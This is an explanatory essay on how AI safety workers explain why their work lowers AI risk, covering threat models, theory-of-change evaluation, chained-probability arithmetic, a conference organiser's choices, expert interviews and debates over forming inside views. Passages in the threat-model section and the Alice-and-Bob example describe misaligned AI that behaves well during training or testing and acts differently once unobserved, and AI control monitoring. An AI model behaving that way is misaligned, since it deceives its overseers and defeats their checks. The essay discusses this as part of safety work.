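# How people who work on AI safety explain why their work reduces AI risk

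## What an explanation of impact has to contain

AI safety covers research, policy work and organising that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. It isn't obvious how their everyday tasks make such a catastrophe less likely. One person runs an experiment on a small language model, another drafts a briefing for a minister's adviser, and a third keeps track of hotel rooms for a conference. In *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future*, a worker in the field lists one day's tasks: a security form for the Australian government, some evaluation submissions to review (an evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do), and the essay itself to edit.

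A theory of impact is a stated chain of causes leading from a piece of work to lower AI risk. These chains tend to be long, most of their steps lie in the future, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. So a project can win users, funding and praise without its staff noticing that it isn't lowering the risk. Some people in the field call this hidden failure.

### What could go wrong

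Every such chain starts from a threat model, a specific account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Three come up most often. In the first, companies train AI systems that are more capable than people, the systems turn out to have goals that nobody intended (they are "misaligned"), and they seize control. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* explains why training might not eliminate such systems. A system that seeks influence will do well in training, because doing well is a good way to get influence, so it looks the same as a system with the intended goals. It keeps behaving well until people could no longer recover if it stopped. In the second threat model, humans could lose their influence for good without anyone seizing control or any AI plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people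 tolerably well largely because they need people's work. Once AI does that work more cheaply, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. The third is misuse, where a person or group uses AI to build a biological weapon, for example, or to attack computer networks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, sorts the risks in a roughly similar way. Its headings are malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the policy institute IISD. People disagree about all three threat models. For example, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms proposed in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind,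 complained more generally that the field did not yet have compelling threat models. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, he says a complete threat model has to explain both how people come to build very powerful AI and how that AI then causes catastrophe, and both explanations have to be about the same kind of AI.

Some would object to starting from catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including bias and privacy violations, and should judge each effort on its merits. Someone who agrees with them will start their explanation differently, but the rest of it needs the same parts.

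### Where the idea comes from

Evaluators of social programmes worked on this question before people in AI safety did. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss looked back over three decades of American anti-poverty programmes. Evaluators had measured many outcomes, such as school attendance and unemployment, but had seldom examined the assumptions behind the programmes. Weiss proposed basing evaluation on the programmes' "theories of change", the usual name outside AI safety for a theory of impact.

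Weiss's example is a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. The sponsors assume that these young people lack jobs because they lack skills and work habits. If the reason is instead a shortage of decent entry-level jobs, as it may be, the course addresses the wrong problem. Weiss lists fifteen small steps on which the course depends. Young people have to hear about it, sign up, attend regularly and learn something. Later, employers have to hire them, and they have to stay in the job. Any of these steps can fail, and in practice many do. By her account, the best courses raise employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent compared with non-participants. Policy circles hailed one San Diego programme as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more participants had jobs than in a control group. The difference later shrank.

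The control group is important because many participants would have found work anyway. The programme caused only the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, which is called its counterfactual impact.

Rogers (2014), in *Theory of Change*, a brief for UNICEF, distinguishes two ways a causal chain can break. Suppose a programme trains officials to write better policy, and no better policy appears. If the sessions were irrelevant or the trainers lacked credibility, the implementation failed and the sessions need improving. If the sessions went well but influential organisations had opposed the policy all along, lack of training wasn't the obstacle. In that case the theory failed, and better sessions won't help.

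People in AI safety have borrowed the exercise. In *Personal Theory of Impact*, a self-paced project from the training provider BlueDot, people spend at least 20 hours over two weeks on a one- or two-page brief setting out what they would work on for six months and why. But the exercise isn't a perfect fit for AI safety. Weiss's evaluators could count who had a job. When the final result will come too late to observe, Rogers suggests using intermediate outcomes as markers of success, and in AI safety nearly all the observable outcomes are intermediate, such as a company adopting a method or a government passing a rule. These are evidence about the middle of the chain, but whether adoption then lowers the risk remains a matter of argument.

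### The five parts

A full explanation covers five things:

1. The threat model.
2. What would have to change for the risk to fall.
3. What the work produces.
4. Who acts on that product, and why they would.
5. How the work compares with what the person could do instead.

One of the stories in *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* makes a convenient example. It concerns AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of AI systems without having to trust them. A researcher wants to develop cheaper ways of monitoring what such systems do. The threat is takeover by misaligned systems. The change required is that companies catch dangerous behaviour while they use systems that are strong but not yet superintelligent. The product is a monitoring technique. Frontier AI companies, the ones that train the most capable general-purpose models, would have to adopt it, and they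 are likelier to adopt something cheap. So the researcher should either work at such a company or publicise the results in a way that gets its attention. (The same writer recalls hearing of a journalist who knew exactly which Biden official a given policy article was meant to reach. Few people need to be that specific, but it helps.)

Most people find the third part the easiest to write because it describes their job. The first two parts rule out more kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough to stop gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. A monitoring researcher who mainly fears that scenario therefore has a good tool for a different problem. People who took the threat model on trust from more experienced colleagues can easily miss this mismatch. So can people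 who start from the tool, which is one reason to write the chain by backchaining, that is, reasoning backwards from the desired outcome to a task one can do now.

The fourth part involves other people's motives. Rogers wants an explanation of how change happens rather than an arrow from an activity to a hoped-for result. "The company adopts the monitor" is only an arrow until somebody explains what the company gains from it.

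### The arithmetic

The chance that a whole chain holds is the product of the chances of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have held:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

For the monitoring researcher's work to prevent a disaster, five things have to happen: she finds a cheap technique that works, a frontier company tests it, the company adopts it, the monitor catches a system attempting something disastrous, and the company responds in time. If each step has a 0.6 chance (an invented number) given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. The plan will probably fail even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

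Each number has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. The third number, for example, is the chance that a company adopts a monitor that it has already tested and that works, which is presumably much higher than the chance that it adopts a monitor picked at random. Multiplying the standalone chances of steps that tend to succeed together gives an answer that is too low.

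Next comes the size of the prize. Suppose that, if the chain holds, existential risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point, or 0.001. Her work is then worth 0.078 × 0.001, a reduction of 7.8 in 100,000, before subtracting what would have happened anyway. Write R for the reduction and P₀ for the chance that the same result comes about without her:

Expected effect = (P × R) − (P₀ × R)

If the company's own staff have a 0.05 chance of getting the same result without her help, her contribution drops by nearly two-thirds, to about 2.8 in 100,000, even though the quality of her research is the same.

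Such figures are not very reliable as measurements, because small differences between estimates compound. A colleague who puts every step at 0.7 gets 0.17 for the chain, and one who puts every step at 0.5 gets 0.03, so a mild disagreement about each step becomes a fivefold disagreement about the total. The figures are more useful for showing which step to work on. Raising a step from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the chance that the whole chain succeeds, while raising one from 0.8 to certainty increases it by only a quarter. If the least likely step is the company agreeing to adopt the monitor, improving the monitor may be a poor use of the next six months.

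A low product also doesn't refute an explanation, because it measures only one route, and work often has several. The monitoring technique might help through a second company, or through a regulator who writes it into a standard. If three independent routes each have a 0.078 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.078)³, or about 0.22. If the routes instead share their first four steps and differ only in the last, the chance is only about 0.12, because one early failure blocks all three. The possibility of other routes is also why a concrete story can be useful even if it is very unlikely to come true in detail. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story* concedes that such a story makes for bad forecasting, but argues that someone who can't imagine even one route from their work to the goal has learned something important.

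In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. They describe four ways to survive: the science stalls, humanity bans further development, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Any one is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success given that the previous ones failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. An optimist and a pessimist whose estimates of each chance of failure differ by a factor of nine therefore differ by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Any theory of impact that includes a figure for the overall risk is subject to the same uncertainty.

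### Helping, helping most, and doing harm

People often say "this work is useful" without saying which of three claims they mean. The weakest is that the work helps at all. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story* gives the example of arguing that one should talk to friends and family about extinction, because avoiding superintelligence takes international coordination, which takes politicians, who listen to the public, which includes one's friends and family. The writer considers this chain sound, but it doesn't establish that talking to one's family is the best thing to do, when one could be talking to a local representative. The writer roughly guesses that each step away from the decision-maker reduces impact by a factor of 5 to 10.

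Options should be compared by the difference a person would make in each, and this can reverse their ranking. Suppose the monitoring researcher could join the frontier company's own team, where the chances of testing and adoption both rise to 0.9. The chance that the whole chain holds would then be about 0.175, more than double the chance if she works outside the company. But if the company would otherwise hire someone nearly as good, who would bring the chance to 0.15, she adds 0.025, less than the 0.028 she would add from outside. With other numbers the job would be clearly better, so it is worth finding out how good the next applicant is before she decides.

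The remaining claim is that the work does no harm, which most theories of impact assume without argument. A company with a cheap monitor might run a more dangerous system than it would have risked without one. If there is a one-in-ten chance of this, and it would raise the risk by half as much as success would have lowered it, the expected harm is 5 in 100,000. That is more than the expected benefit of her work, which was 2.8 in 100,000.

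Whether the work lowers or raises the risk sometimes depends on which survival story one believes. Christiano worries that a world good at stopping small AI failures may never have the medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. Cappelen and colleagues argue along similar lines that people who are counting on a ban should try to make sure that an accident, when it comes, leads to a ban. Preventing the accident would avoid its direct harm but also remove the occasion for the ban.

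Some senior people in the field share these doubts. According to *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*, the AI safety veteran Holden Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, and Jesse Clifton stepped down in 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk for similar reasons. Work with a 49% chance of doing harm may still be worth doing if its good outcomes would be much larger than its bad ones, but anyone defending it has to argue that they would be. People who have built careers in AI safety are badly placed to judge that argument because, as one of them admits in the forum discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale), they probably have a bias towards believing that the work does good.

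The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's handbook on evaluation for officials, offers a partial remedy. It suggests setting out a "negative programme theory", a list of all the reasons why the steps might not happen and the desired outcome might not follow. The monitoring researcher's list would include the possibility that the company never reads her paper. She would have to add the possibility that the company reads it and feels safe enough to go faster, since a list of reasons why the steps might fail doesn't automatically cover the ways in which their success could backfire.

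## An events organiser planning a conference

In a forum comment from early 2025, Jonathan Claybrough, a software engineer who moved into AI safety teaching and strategy, guessed that fewer than half of the people who work professionally on reducing existential risk from AI could explain, accurately and logically, where the risk comes from and why their own work helps. He thought an even better explanation would compare that work with something else they could be doing. His guess includes people who work in operations (events, hiring, running the office) at nonprofits like the Future of Life Institute.

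This is an impression from conversations, not a survey. Claybrough doesn't say how many people he talked to or how he met them. He has taught at an AI safety training camp and sits on the boards of two AI safety organisations, so he may meet more newcomers than most people in the field do.

He finds the situation disappointing mainly because it looks easy to fix. He thinks the basics aren't that hard, and that people who knew them could judge strategic questions for themselves and notice when their way of carrying out a plan no longer served its purpose.

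### Planning with and without a model

Claybrough gives the example of an operations person who has money for a half-day conference and has to pick a city and a guest list. He asks what she would do with and without a "model", meaning a simple account of where AI risk comes from and what would reduce it.

An organiser who can't explain how her conference would reduce AI risk can still copy other events. She might put on a small version of EA Global, a series of conferences for the effective altruism movement, or something like a scientific meeting. Claybrough thinks this is okay and probably not a total waste of money. But someone who doesn't know the arguments may do harm without realising, for instance by giving a platform to the wrong people.

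In the model he then gives her, people are steadily improving AI, and deploying powerful autonomous systems with today's safety methods and governance might result in a takeover or gradual disempowerment. Safety methods and governance therefore need to be as good as possible by the time anyone can build such systems. People can help in three ways: slow down dangerous development, speed up work on alignment (preventing misaligned systems), or speed up good governance.

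Each of these needs a smaller model of its own, and Claybrough works out the one for governance. In that model, better governance comes from better knowledge of the risk, including laboratory demonstrations of early warning signs and more scientific agreement about what to avoid. That knowledge has to reach policymakers, and it has to reach the public because politicians need public support to pass rules that limit economic activity. Technically competent people also have to keep writing better policy proposals, probably leading towards international regulation.

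The table sets out the organiser's choices. The last column shows her choices in an invented variation where she wants to help alignment research instead.

| Choice | No model | Aim: better governance | Aim: better alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Wherever similar events took place | Washington, Brussels or Geneva, close to governments or major media | San Francisco or London, close to many of the researchers |
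| Guests | People who usually attend | People with influence among policymakers, academics or the media | Researchers with new results, engineers who could use them |
| Format | Talks and networking | Interactive sessions on risk scenarios and what they imply for policy | Working sessions on unsolved technical problems |
| Measure of success | Attendance, satisfaction | Change in guests' understanding, from surveys or conversations before and after | Joint projects still running six months later |

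Claybrough adds that a very thorough organiser would also ask other organisers what they have tried, what worked and what nobody is doing. But an organiser can make most of the choices in the third column without asking them.

His sketch is weaker on who acts on the product and why. Even if a guest goes home with a much better understanding of AI takeover, somebody still has to do something differently as a result, and a survey of understanding won't detect whether they do. Such a survey can even favour the wrong event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one event would raise 60 students' average score on a quiz about AI risk from 40 to 70, while another would raise 15 legislative aides' average from 50 to 60. The students gain 1,800 points in total and the aides gain 150, so the student event looks twelve times better.

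*Have an Unreasonably Specific Story* guesses that each step away from the decision-maker reduces impact by a factor of 5 to 10, which can change that result. If the students are one step further from a legislator than the aides are, the student event is still better, though only narrowly if the factor is 10. If they are two steps further away, the factor becomes 25 to 100 and the event for aides is clearly better. The organiser therefore has to trace how a student's knowledge would reach a legislator before she can use her survey results to choose between the events.

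It also isn't obvious who the wrong people are, even to someone with a model. In another comment, Claybrough asked how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, was making the world better. He worried that it was speeding up AI development by informing investors and building benchmarks, and he had just listened to its staff discuss AI replacing human workers within 5 to 10 years without a hint that this might be dangerous. He said his question wasn't rhetorical and listed ways he might be wrong, such as that governments may manage AI better if they learn early how much it matters economically. But in an interview for Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the researcher Richard Ngo had picked out Epoch's work as an example of solid fundamental research. An organiser deciding whether to invite a speaker from Epoch could get opposite advice from two people who have both thought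 hard about AI risk.

### What goes wrong without a model

Copying an earlier event's format works when both events have the same purpose. The usual formats work well for introducing people in the field to each other. If the organiser needs to reach officials who have never heard of the field, even a well-run copy may mostly attract people who already agree.

Delegating to the organiser is also harder if she doesn't know what the conference is for. Suppose her director asks for a hundred guests in Brussels in March, and a frontier AI company then offers to cover the whole cost in return for giving the opening speech. The brief doesn't mention sponsors. If she knows that the event is supposed to help officials regulate such companies, she can see the problem and perhaps offer the company a place on a panel with one of its critics instead. If she knows only the brief, she can accept because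 the offer balances her budget, or she can ask the director. Asking is sensible, but she will have to ask again when a speaker drops out or a journalist wants to attend, and before long the director is making every decision that matters. A longer brief would help a bit, but it wouldn't cover everything that comes up.

Claybrough stresses this dependence on others more than any other drawback, because he wants more people to be able to assess strategic decisions on their own. The dependence also lets a director's mistakes reach the event uncorrected, because nobody below the director can spot them.

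Having a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, though. Claybrough, for example, once went to reset a heater in a rickety house, noticed that the air smelled bad and that the exhaust pipe was crooked and unsealed, and carried on with his day. He has an engineering education and could have modelled nearly everything about the system except that repeatedly burning the same air produces carbon monoxide. But resetting the heater was a routine chore, and shoddy things looked normal in that house. An organiser who understands AI risk could likewise stop thinking about it while doing routine work such as invoices.

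### Who needs to know

An obvious reply to Claybrough is that organisations divide labour so that not everyone has to understand everything. A cancer hospital doesn't test its accountants on chemotherapy, and it isn't clear why an AI safety nonprofit should be any different.

People who recruit for AI safety organisations often separate specialist operations, such as finance, legal work and HR administration, from generalist operations, such as running programmes and finding people to hire. An experienced accountant with no background in AI safety can usually do the accounts well, but someone who chooses fellows for a training programme needs some idea of what the fellows are meant to do.

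Job titles are only a rough guide, however. A more direct test is whether two plausible threat models would lead to different choices. The conference needs lunch, insurance and a working microphone under any threat model, but the guest list depends heavily on which one is right. By this test, Claybrough's argument applies to programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, communications staff and the heads of organisations, and to specialists when they make an unusual decision. A lawyer can ignore AI risk when drafting an ordinary lease, but not when drafting a confidentiality agreement that might stop staff from reporting a danger.

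It also matters whether somebody else checks the choice. A conference team of five may do well if one member understands the purpose and approves the programme, the guests and the sponsors. So the "fewer than half" figure is hard to interpret, even if it's correct. The field has little to worry about if the people who can't explain the risk mostly handle payroll and catering, but it would have a serious problem if they were choosing whom to fund, even if they were only a tenth of the workforce.

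People who run AI safety organisations disagree about whether to hire generalists who lack this understanding. Some say that a competent senior professional can learn enough about the field in weeks, while professional judgement and contacts outside the field take years to acquire. They add that the field is short of people who know how governments and businesses work, and that requiring fluency in its vocabulary screens those people out. Hiring managers may also mistake someone who doesn't yet know the arguments for someone who doesn't care.

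Sceptics doubt that a few weeks are enough without a lot of individual mentoring, which nobody has time to give. They argue that an organisation that hires a programme manager with no grasp of strategy will have to either limit how far she can be promoted or let her drift into making decisions she isn't equipped to make. Unlike an accountant, who may be happy to stay in the same role, a programme manager generally expects to end up deciding which programmes to run. Even if her first employer is careful, another organisation may see "AI safety" on her CV and hire her for a strategic role.

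Claybrough wants operations staff to understand the risk, but he also thinks the basics are easy to teach, so an organisation could hire the experienced events manager and give her a fortnight to learn them. That would probably be enough for choosing Brussels over a cheaper city. It might not be enough for the Epoch question, because she could learn to summarise both serious views without having the judgement to choose between them.

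The same disagreement underlies the claim that generalists are now scarcer than researchers. People who make this claim say that a vacancy outside research can attract hundreds of applications but hardly any suitable candidates. But they require familiarity with AI safety, so part of the shortage exists because capable people haven't learned the basics. Others blame organisations that hire mainly through personal connections, or funders who pay for training courses more readily than for jobs.

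Claybrough dislikes calling any one thing "the constraint" on AI safety, because more money and more people would each get more work done. The term fits a factory where everything passes through one slow machine, so that speeding up the others achieves nothing. He suspects that people who call talent the constraint usually mean only that a bit more talent would help more than a bit more money. Funders are already trying to balance the two, so the difference may be small.

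### What people in the field say when asked

McLean's interviews, which include the one with Ngo, are the nearest thing to a check on Claybrough's impression. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts from March 2023 to February 2024 and published the results in May 2024. The questions covered much of what a theory of impact has to contain. McLean asked what the first human-level AI will look like and when it will arrive; how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and how likely that is; what the AI safety community will have done if it ends up preventing one; which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most, by what route, and whether it could backfire; and what mistakes the community has made. McLean asked people to answer from their own understanding, as far as they could, and not to defer to anyone.

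Seven people accepted the story of takeover by misaligned AI at least to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, pointed out that current language models usually understand what people mean, and thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of takeover at around 1% and was more concerned about extreme inequality becoming permanent, at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield described a scenario in which AI systems that can't follow social and legal rules spread through banks and courts until people stop trusting those institutions and the economy collapses.

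On prevention, eight respondents emphasised technical solutions and seven emphasised regulation, though two others said they weren't enthusiastic about regulation. Three wanted to slow AI development, and one explicitly opposed slowing it. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the inner workings of neural networks. Six people chose it and two spoke against it.

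These counts are minimums. *Big Picture AI Safety* warns that when seven people expressed a view, the other ten didn't necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every interview.

Some of this supports Claybrough. Many respondents were very uncertain about the future, and McLean often had to press them for "some plausible-sounding vignette". Four leaned strongly towards thinking that the future will be too complicated for a simple story. Four thought that people in AI safety don't think for themselves enough, and one interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, said that many are probably deferring to others without realising it. Ryan Greenblatt's impression was that most of what people in the field were doing looked perhaps three times worse than it would if they understood the situation better.

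But a handful of respondents objected to the whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of impact. When McLean asked Ngo how building good scientific institutions would reduce the risk, Ngo said he could make up answers but mostly tried not to. He considers it "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps", usually in ways nobody can predict, and he sees the history of science as a series of failed plans and accidental discoveries. This is a respectable reason for a researcher not to specify every step. But it doesn't help the organiser much in choosing a city and a guest list, because nearly any choice is compatible with the idea that understanding helps.

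Another respondent, Holly Elmore, was less concerned with which catastrophe was most likely than with the lack of reassurance. If she can't see why AI couldn't cause disaster, she assumes that it could, and finds that unacceptable. A general worry like hers can be an adequate basis for a broad remedy such as slowing everything down, which would help in many scenarios, though Claybrough might criticise her for lacking a specific story. Someone designing a test for one dangerous behaviour needs to be much more specific.

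None of this shows whether Claybrough's "fewer than half" is right. McLean looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, and preferred senior people who were easy to find, whereas Claybrough was talking about the whole workforce, including operations staff. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early AI safety organisation, took part. The questions were about the field's best options, not whether the respondent's own job did any good. Nobody marked the answers, which would be difficult because Claybrough asks for accounts that are both accurate and logically sound. A marker could check the logic, but to judge accuracy they would have to decide whether Turner or the seven who took the takeover story seriously were right.

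Larger surveys are even less relevant to the claim. *Big Picture AI Safety* refers to an earlier survey, whose size it gives as 135, about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. It also cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which 2,704 machine learning researchers gave a median 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, such as by causing human extinction. Most machine learning researchers aren't working to reduce that risk, and a person can estimate a probability or choose a scenario from a list without being able to explain how anyone's work would prevent a catastrophe.

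The scenarios people pick may also be a poor guide to their reasons for their work. In *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, Clarke notes that respondents to one survey of risk scenarios were very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped, and that fields of work don't match scenarios one to one. For example, some kinds of better cooperation would probably make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely. Two organisers who disagree about which is the bigger danger could therefore sensibly plan the same conference.

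### Whether the efforts add up

Even if people in AI safety have good explanations of how their work reduces risk, the field could still fail if those explanations don't fit together. Some people in the field therefore want a central plan, public and simple enough for anyone to see where their own work fits. They suggest asking whether AI would be safe if a given project succeeded completely. Usually it wouldn't. A perfect method for controlling a misaligned system wouldn't help with developers who refuse to use it, and an agreement between the United States and China would still need enforcement and wouldn't bind a third country. If technical researchers assume that governance people are handling adoption, but governance people are busy with export controls on chips, nobody may be working on it.

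BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* says such a plan should answer "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" covers both people's motives and how their work contributes to the goal. "Everyone will just cooperate" and "solve alignment somehow" don't meet that standard. People following such a plan could do different things, but their work would have to fit together. This could help the organiser decide where to hold her conference. If three groups were already briefing officials in Brussels and nobody was talking to officials in Geneva, she would have a reason to choose Geneva.

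Getting people to agree on a single plan is hard. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a response to a 2026 proposal, the blogger Zvi thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but says that anyone who disagrees should reject Plan A or anything like it, and should say so plainly. Judging by McLean's interviews, even specialists have disagreements that large. A single plan could also lead the whole field into the same mistake and leave unusual ideas that turn out to be right without support. Supporters reply that people can at least see from the gaps in a public plan where work is needed, and that the plan can set money aside for alternatives. Even so, someone has to notice when the plan is wrong, and people who know only their own part of it are unlikely to.

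## A newcomer told to form their own view

People who join AI safety often hear that they should be able to spot a bad plan for themselves. In the field's vocabulary, they should form an inside view: a view they have reasoned out from the arguments and can defend without citing anyone's authority. The alternative is deference, which means adopting a conclusion because people they trust hold it. (Forecasters use "inside view" differently, for a gut judgement about one case as opposed to a base rate from similar cases.)

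In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda describes how the advice to form his own view nearly drove him out of the field. He started taking AI risk seriously in his last year as an undergraduate. He thought he had to work out by himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research would help most, or he might take a job in the wrong area. He also thought it was bad and low-status to work on something because clever people endorsed it. But the clever people contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong, and he was supposed to do better within a few months. He also had a safe alternative in quantitative finance, which he already knew he would enjoy.

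Nanda got unstuck when he realised he could try the work without settling the question. He took a year out for three internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, knowing he could go back to finance if they went badly. He asked the researchers he met why their work mattered. One of them, at OpenAI, said he had started without a clear inside view and formed one gradually on the job. Nanda then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability. A few months in, he still had big gaps in his understanding where he was confused or deferring to others, but he didn't think they were holding him back much.

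### Four reasons to have a view

Nanda gives four reasons for forming an inside view, and he rates them very differently.

The obvious reason to form your own view is truth, since people who defer may trust the wrong experts. He is mostly unconvinced, because it doesn't seem hard to find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and to average their opinions. In a follow-up post, he went further and suggested going with the majority of the five most respected alignment researchers, or even picking one at random and believing everything that person believes. He predicts that either method would beat the vast majority of inside views. People's own views always feel true to them, even when they contradict each other.

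Another reason is that if everybody defers, a belief can spread through a group without anyone checking it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a senior researcher has evidence that should move an undecided person to odds of 3 to 1 that a research direction is worthwhile. A student takes up the direction purely on her word. A third person sees two supporters, treats them as independent, and multiplies the odds to 9 to 1. A fourth sees three supporters and arrives at 27 to 1, or about 96%, although nobody after the first person has looked at any evidence. To avoid contributing to this, Nanda keeps what he believes from his own reasoning separate from what he believes after taking other people's opinions into account. He considers the problem real but wouldn't devote more than 5% of his effort to it.

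Motivation matters most to him, because he overthinks things and finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. He sees this as a trait of his own, and other people may not share it.

The remaining reason to form a view is that it improves the research. A researcher makes many small choices every day, and making them well takes some idea of why the work matters and what is going on. Nanda imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. On reflection, he should give each a 10% chance of being right, but if he split his time between their ten agendas, he would get little done on any of them. He would do better to pick one researcher at random and fully adopt that person's views while working, which gives him a one-in-ten chance of contributing properly to the right agenda.

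He warns that this kind of understanding doesn't make the research useful. Pure mathematicians need it too, and he thinks people in some areas of AI safety can do good research without reducing existential risk at all. So a researcher with excellent taste might still fail to reduce that risk, and the failure might go unnoticed.

### Alice and Bob

Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher who had complained about the lack of compelling threat models, wrote a long reply to the follow-up post. Nanda had opened the post with truth as the obvious reason to form inside views, but Shah thinks truth is mostly irrelevant. He takes no position on whether deference produces more accurate beliefs. He thinks researchers need a detailed inside view to find out things nobody knows yet, even if deferring would make them right more often.

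In Shah's example, Bob wants to get into the field and asks Alice, an expert he trusts, what is most valuable to work on. She says "probably robustness of neural networks" (roughly, getting networks to keep working properly on unusual inputs). Alice has a detailed picture of how alignment could fail and what might prevent it, but she has had to reduce it to a few words. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, Shah expects him to improve some kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind and that is useless for alignment.

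Bob might train an image classifier to handle blurry and badly lit images, because standard benchmarks include them. Alice may have been worried about an AI that behaves well in tests and badly once it notices that nobody is testing it. Bob will also have to choose a model, decide which failures to count, and decide when a result is good enough to stop. He can't ask Alice about every choice, and he can't work out the answers from the word "robustness" alone.

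Shah advises Bob to think first about how a solution to robustness would reduce AI risk. Senior researchers, Shah says, are useful "for deciding what to think about, rather than what to believe". Bob may conclude that a different problem is more valuable, such as impact regularisation, which means training an AI to avoid large side effects. If he had to bet on who was right, he should probably bet on Alice. But he has to choose a project, and Shah supposes that he has perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, because he doesn't share Alice's understanding of it, and perhaps a 50% chance on impact regularisation. Robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up for that difference.

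Shah's numbers are only illustrative, but his conclusion holds even if Bob respects Alice a great deal. Suppose Bob gives her an 80% chance of being right, and that work on the wrong problem is useless. His chance of doing something useful is then 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 on robustness and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on impact regularisation, about twelve times as high. The result depends much more on the 1% than on his confidence in Alice. If she supervised him and his chance of progress on robustness rose to 30%, his chance of doing something useful there would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and he should work on her problem. Shah makes the same exception, saying that carrying out Alice's agenda with her as a mentor would probably do more good than either of Bob's other options.

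This explained much of Shah's disagreement with Nanda, who had written that he knew people doing great safety work without an inside view. Shah could think of such people working under a mentor who had an inside view, but he couldn't immediately think of any doing great independent research. Nanda agreed, and said he had understated the value of inside views for people who want to lead research, though he thought they could form them on the job. He had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, who often hear the same advice.

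Shah had assumed that the advice was for researchers. He would ask everyone else only to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to a question they haven't heard before. He has considered testing this by asking people to describe an experiment that would show an AI pursuing an intermediate goal, such as gaining resources, that is useful for almost any final goal. The description would need enough detail for a programmer to run the experiment today. That test would still be demanding for Claybrough's events organiser, who could choose Brussels over San Francisco without being able to pass it.

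Nanda and Shah also formed their views in different ways. Nanda recommends doing research, talking to people and letting views develop. Shah says he formed his by locking himself in his room for months to think about safety, though he also read a lot and had some conversations with other graduate students. He says people who work on a topic come to understand it, but an overall view of the risk has to come from thinking because nobody can run experiments on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a future AI about as capable as people in all areas). Nanda conceded that his advice might not generalise.

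Nor does either of them think that anyone can do entirely without deference. Nanda's method for making progress is to take a large claim, such as "it is valuable to work on reducing the risk from AGI", and split it into smaller ones:

- AGI will probably arrive within 50 years.
- By default, it will likely want to do something catastrophic.
- If it wants to, it will likely succeed.
- People can do something now to make this less likely.

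A newcomer can accept some of these claims on trust and split others further. Even Shah relies on other people for the data on how quickly computer chips have improved. He likes splitting claims as a way to measure how detailed a view is, but he is less sure that it's a good way to build one, because a beginner's first attempt will probably be bad.

Shah often encourages people to form inside views, so he asked how many of them run into the sort of trouble Nanda had. Nanda guessed "maybe 40%". He based this only on conversations with people who had found his posts helpful or the process stressful, and he pointed out that they weren't a representative group.

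### A data scientist who couldn't decide

Nanda had tried to decide too much before he knew the field. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), Ada, a data scientist in Finland, describes being unable to form an opinion despite having a degree in machine learning and about five years of work in it. She was also helping to run the country's effective altruism group, where AI safety came up constantly.

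For years she avoided forming her own view. She said she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk anyway. Later she decided that other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, were much likelier, until she noticed that she found risks plausible only in fields she knew nothing about. She also discovered that people were deferring to her, though she had no settled opinion. One told her that they now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think it was important.

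So she set out to read until she either agreed or could say exactly why she didn't. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about copying the values of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse. She liked Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* much better. After an introductory course, she could explain why a very intelligent system wouldn't automatically share human values, but she still couldn't say how worried she was.

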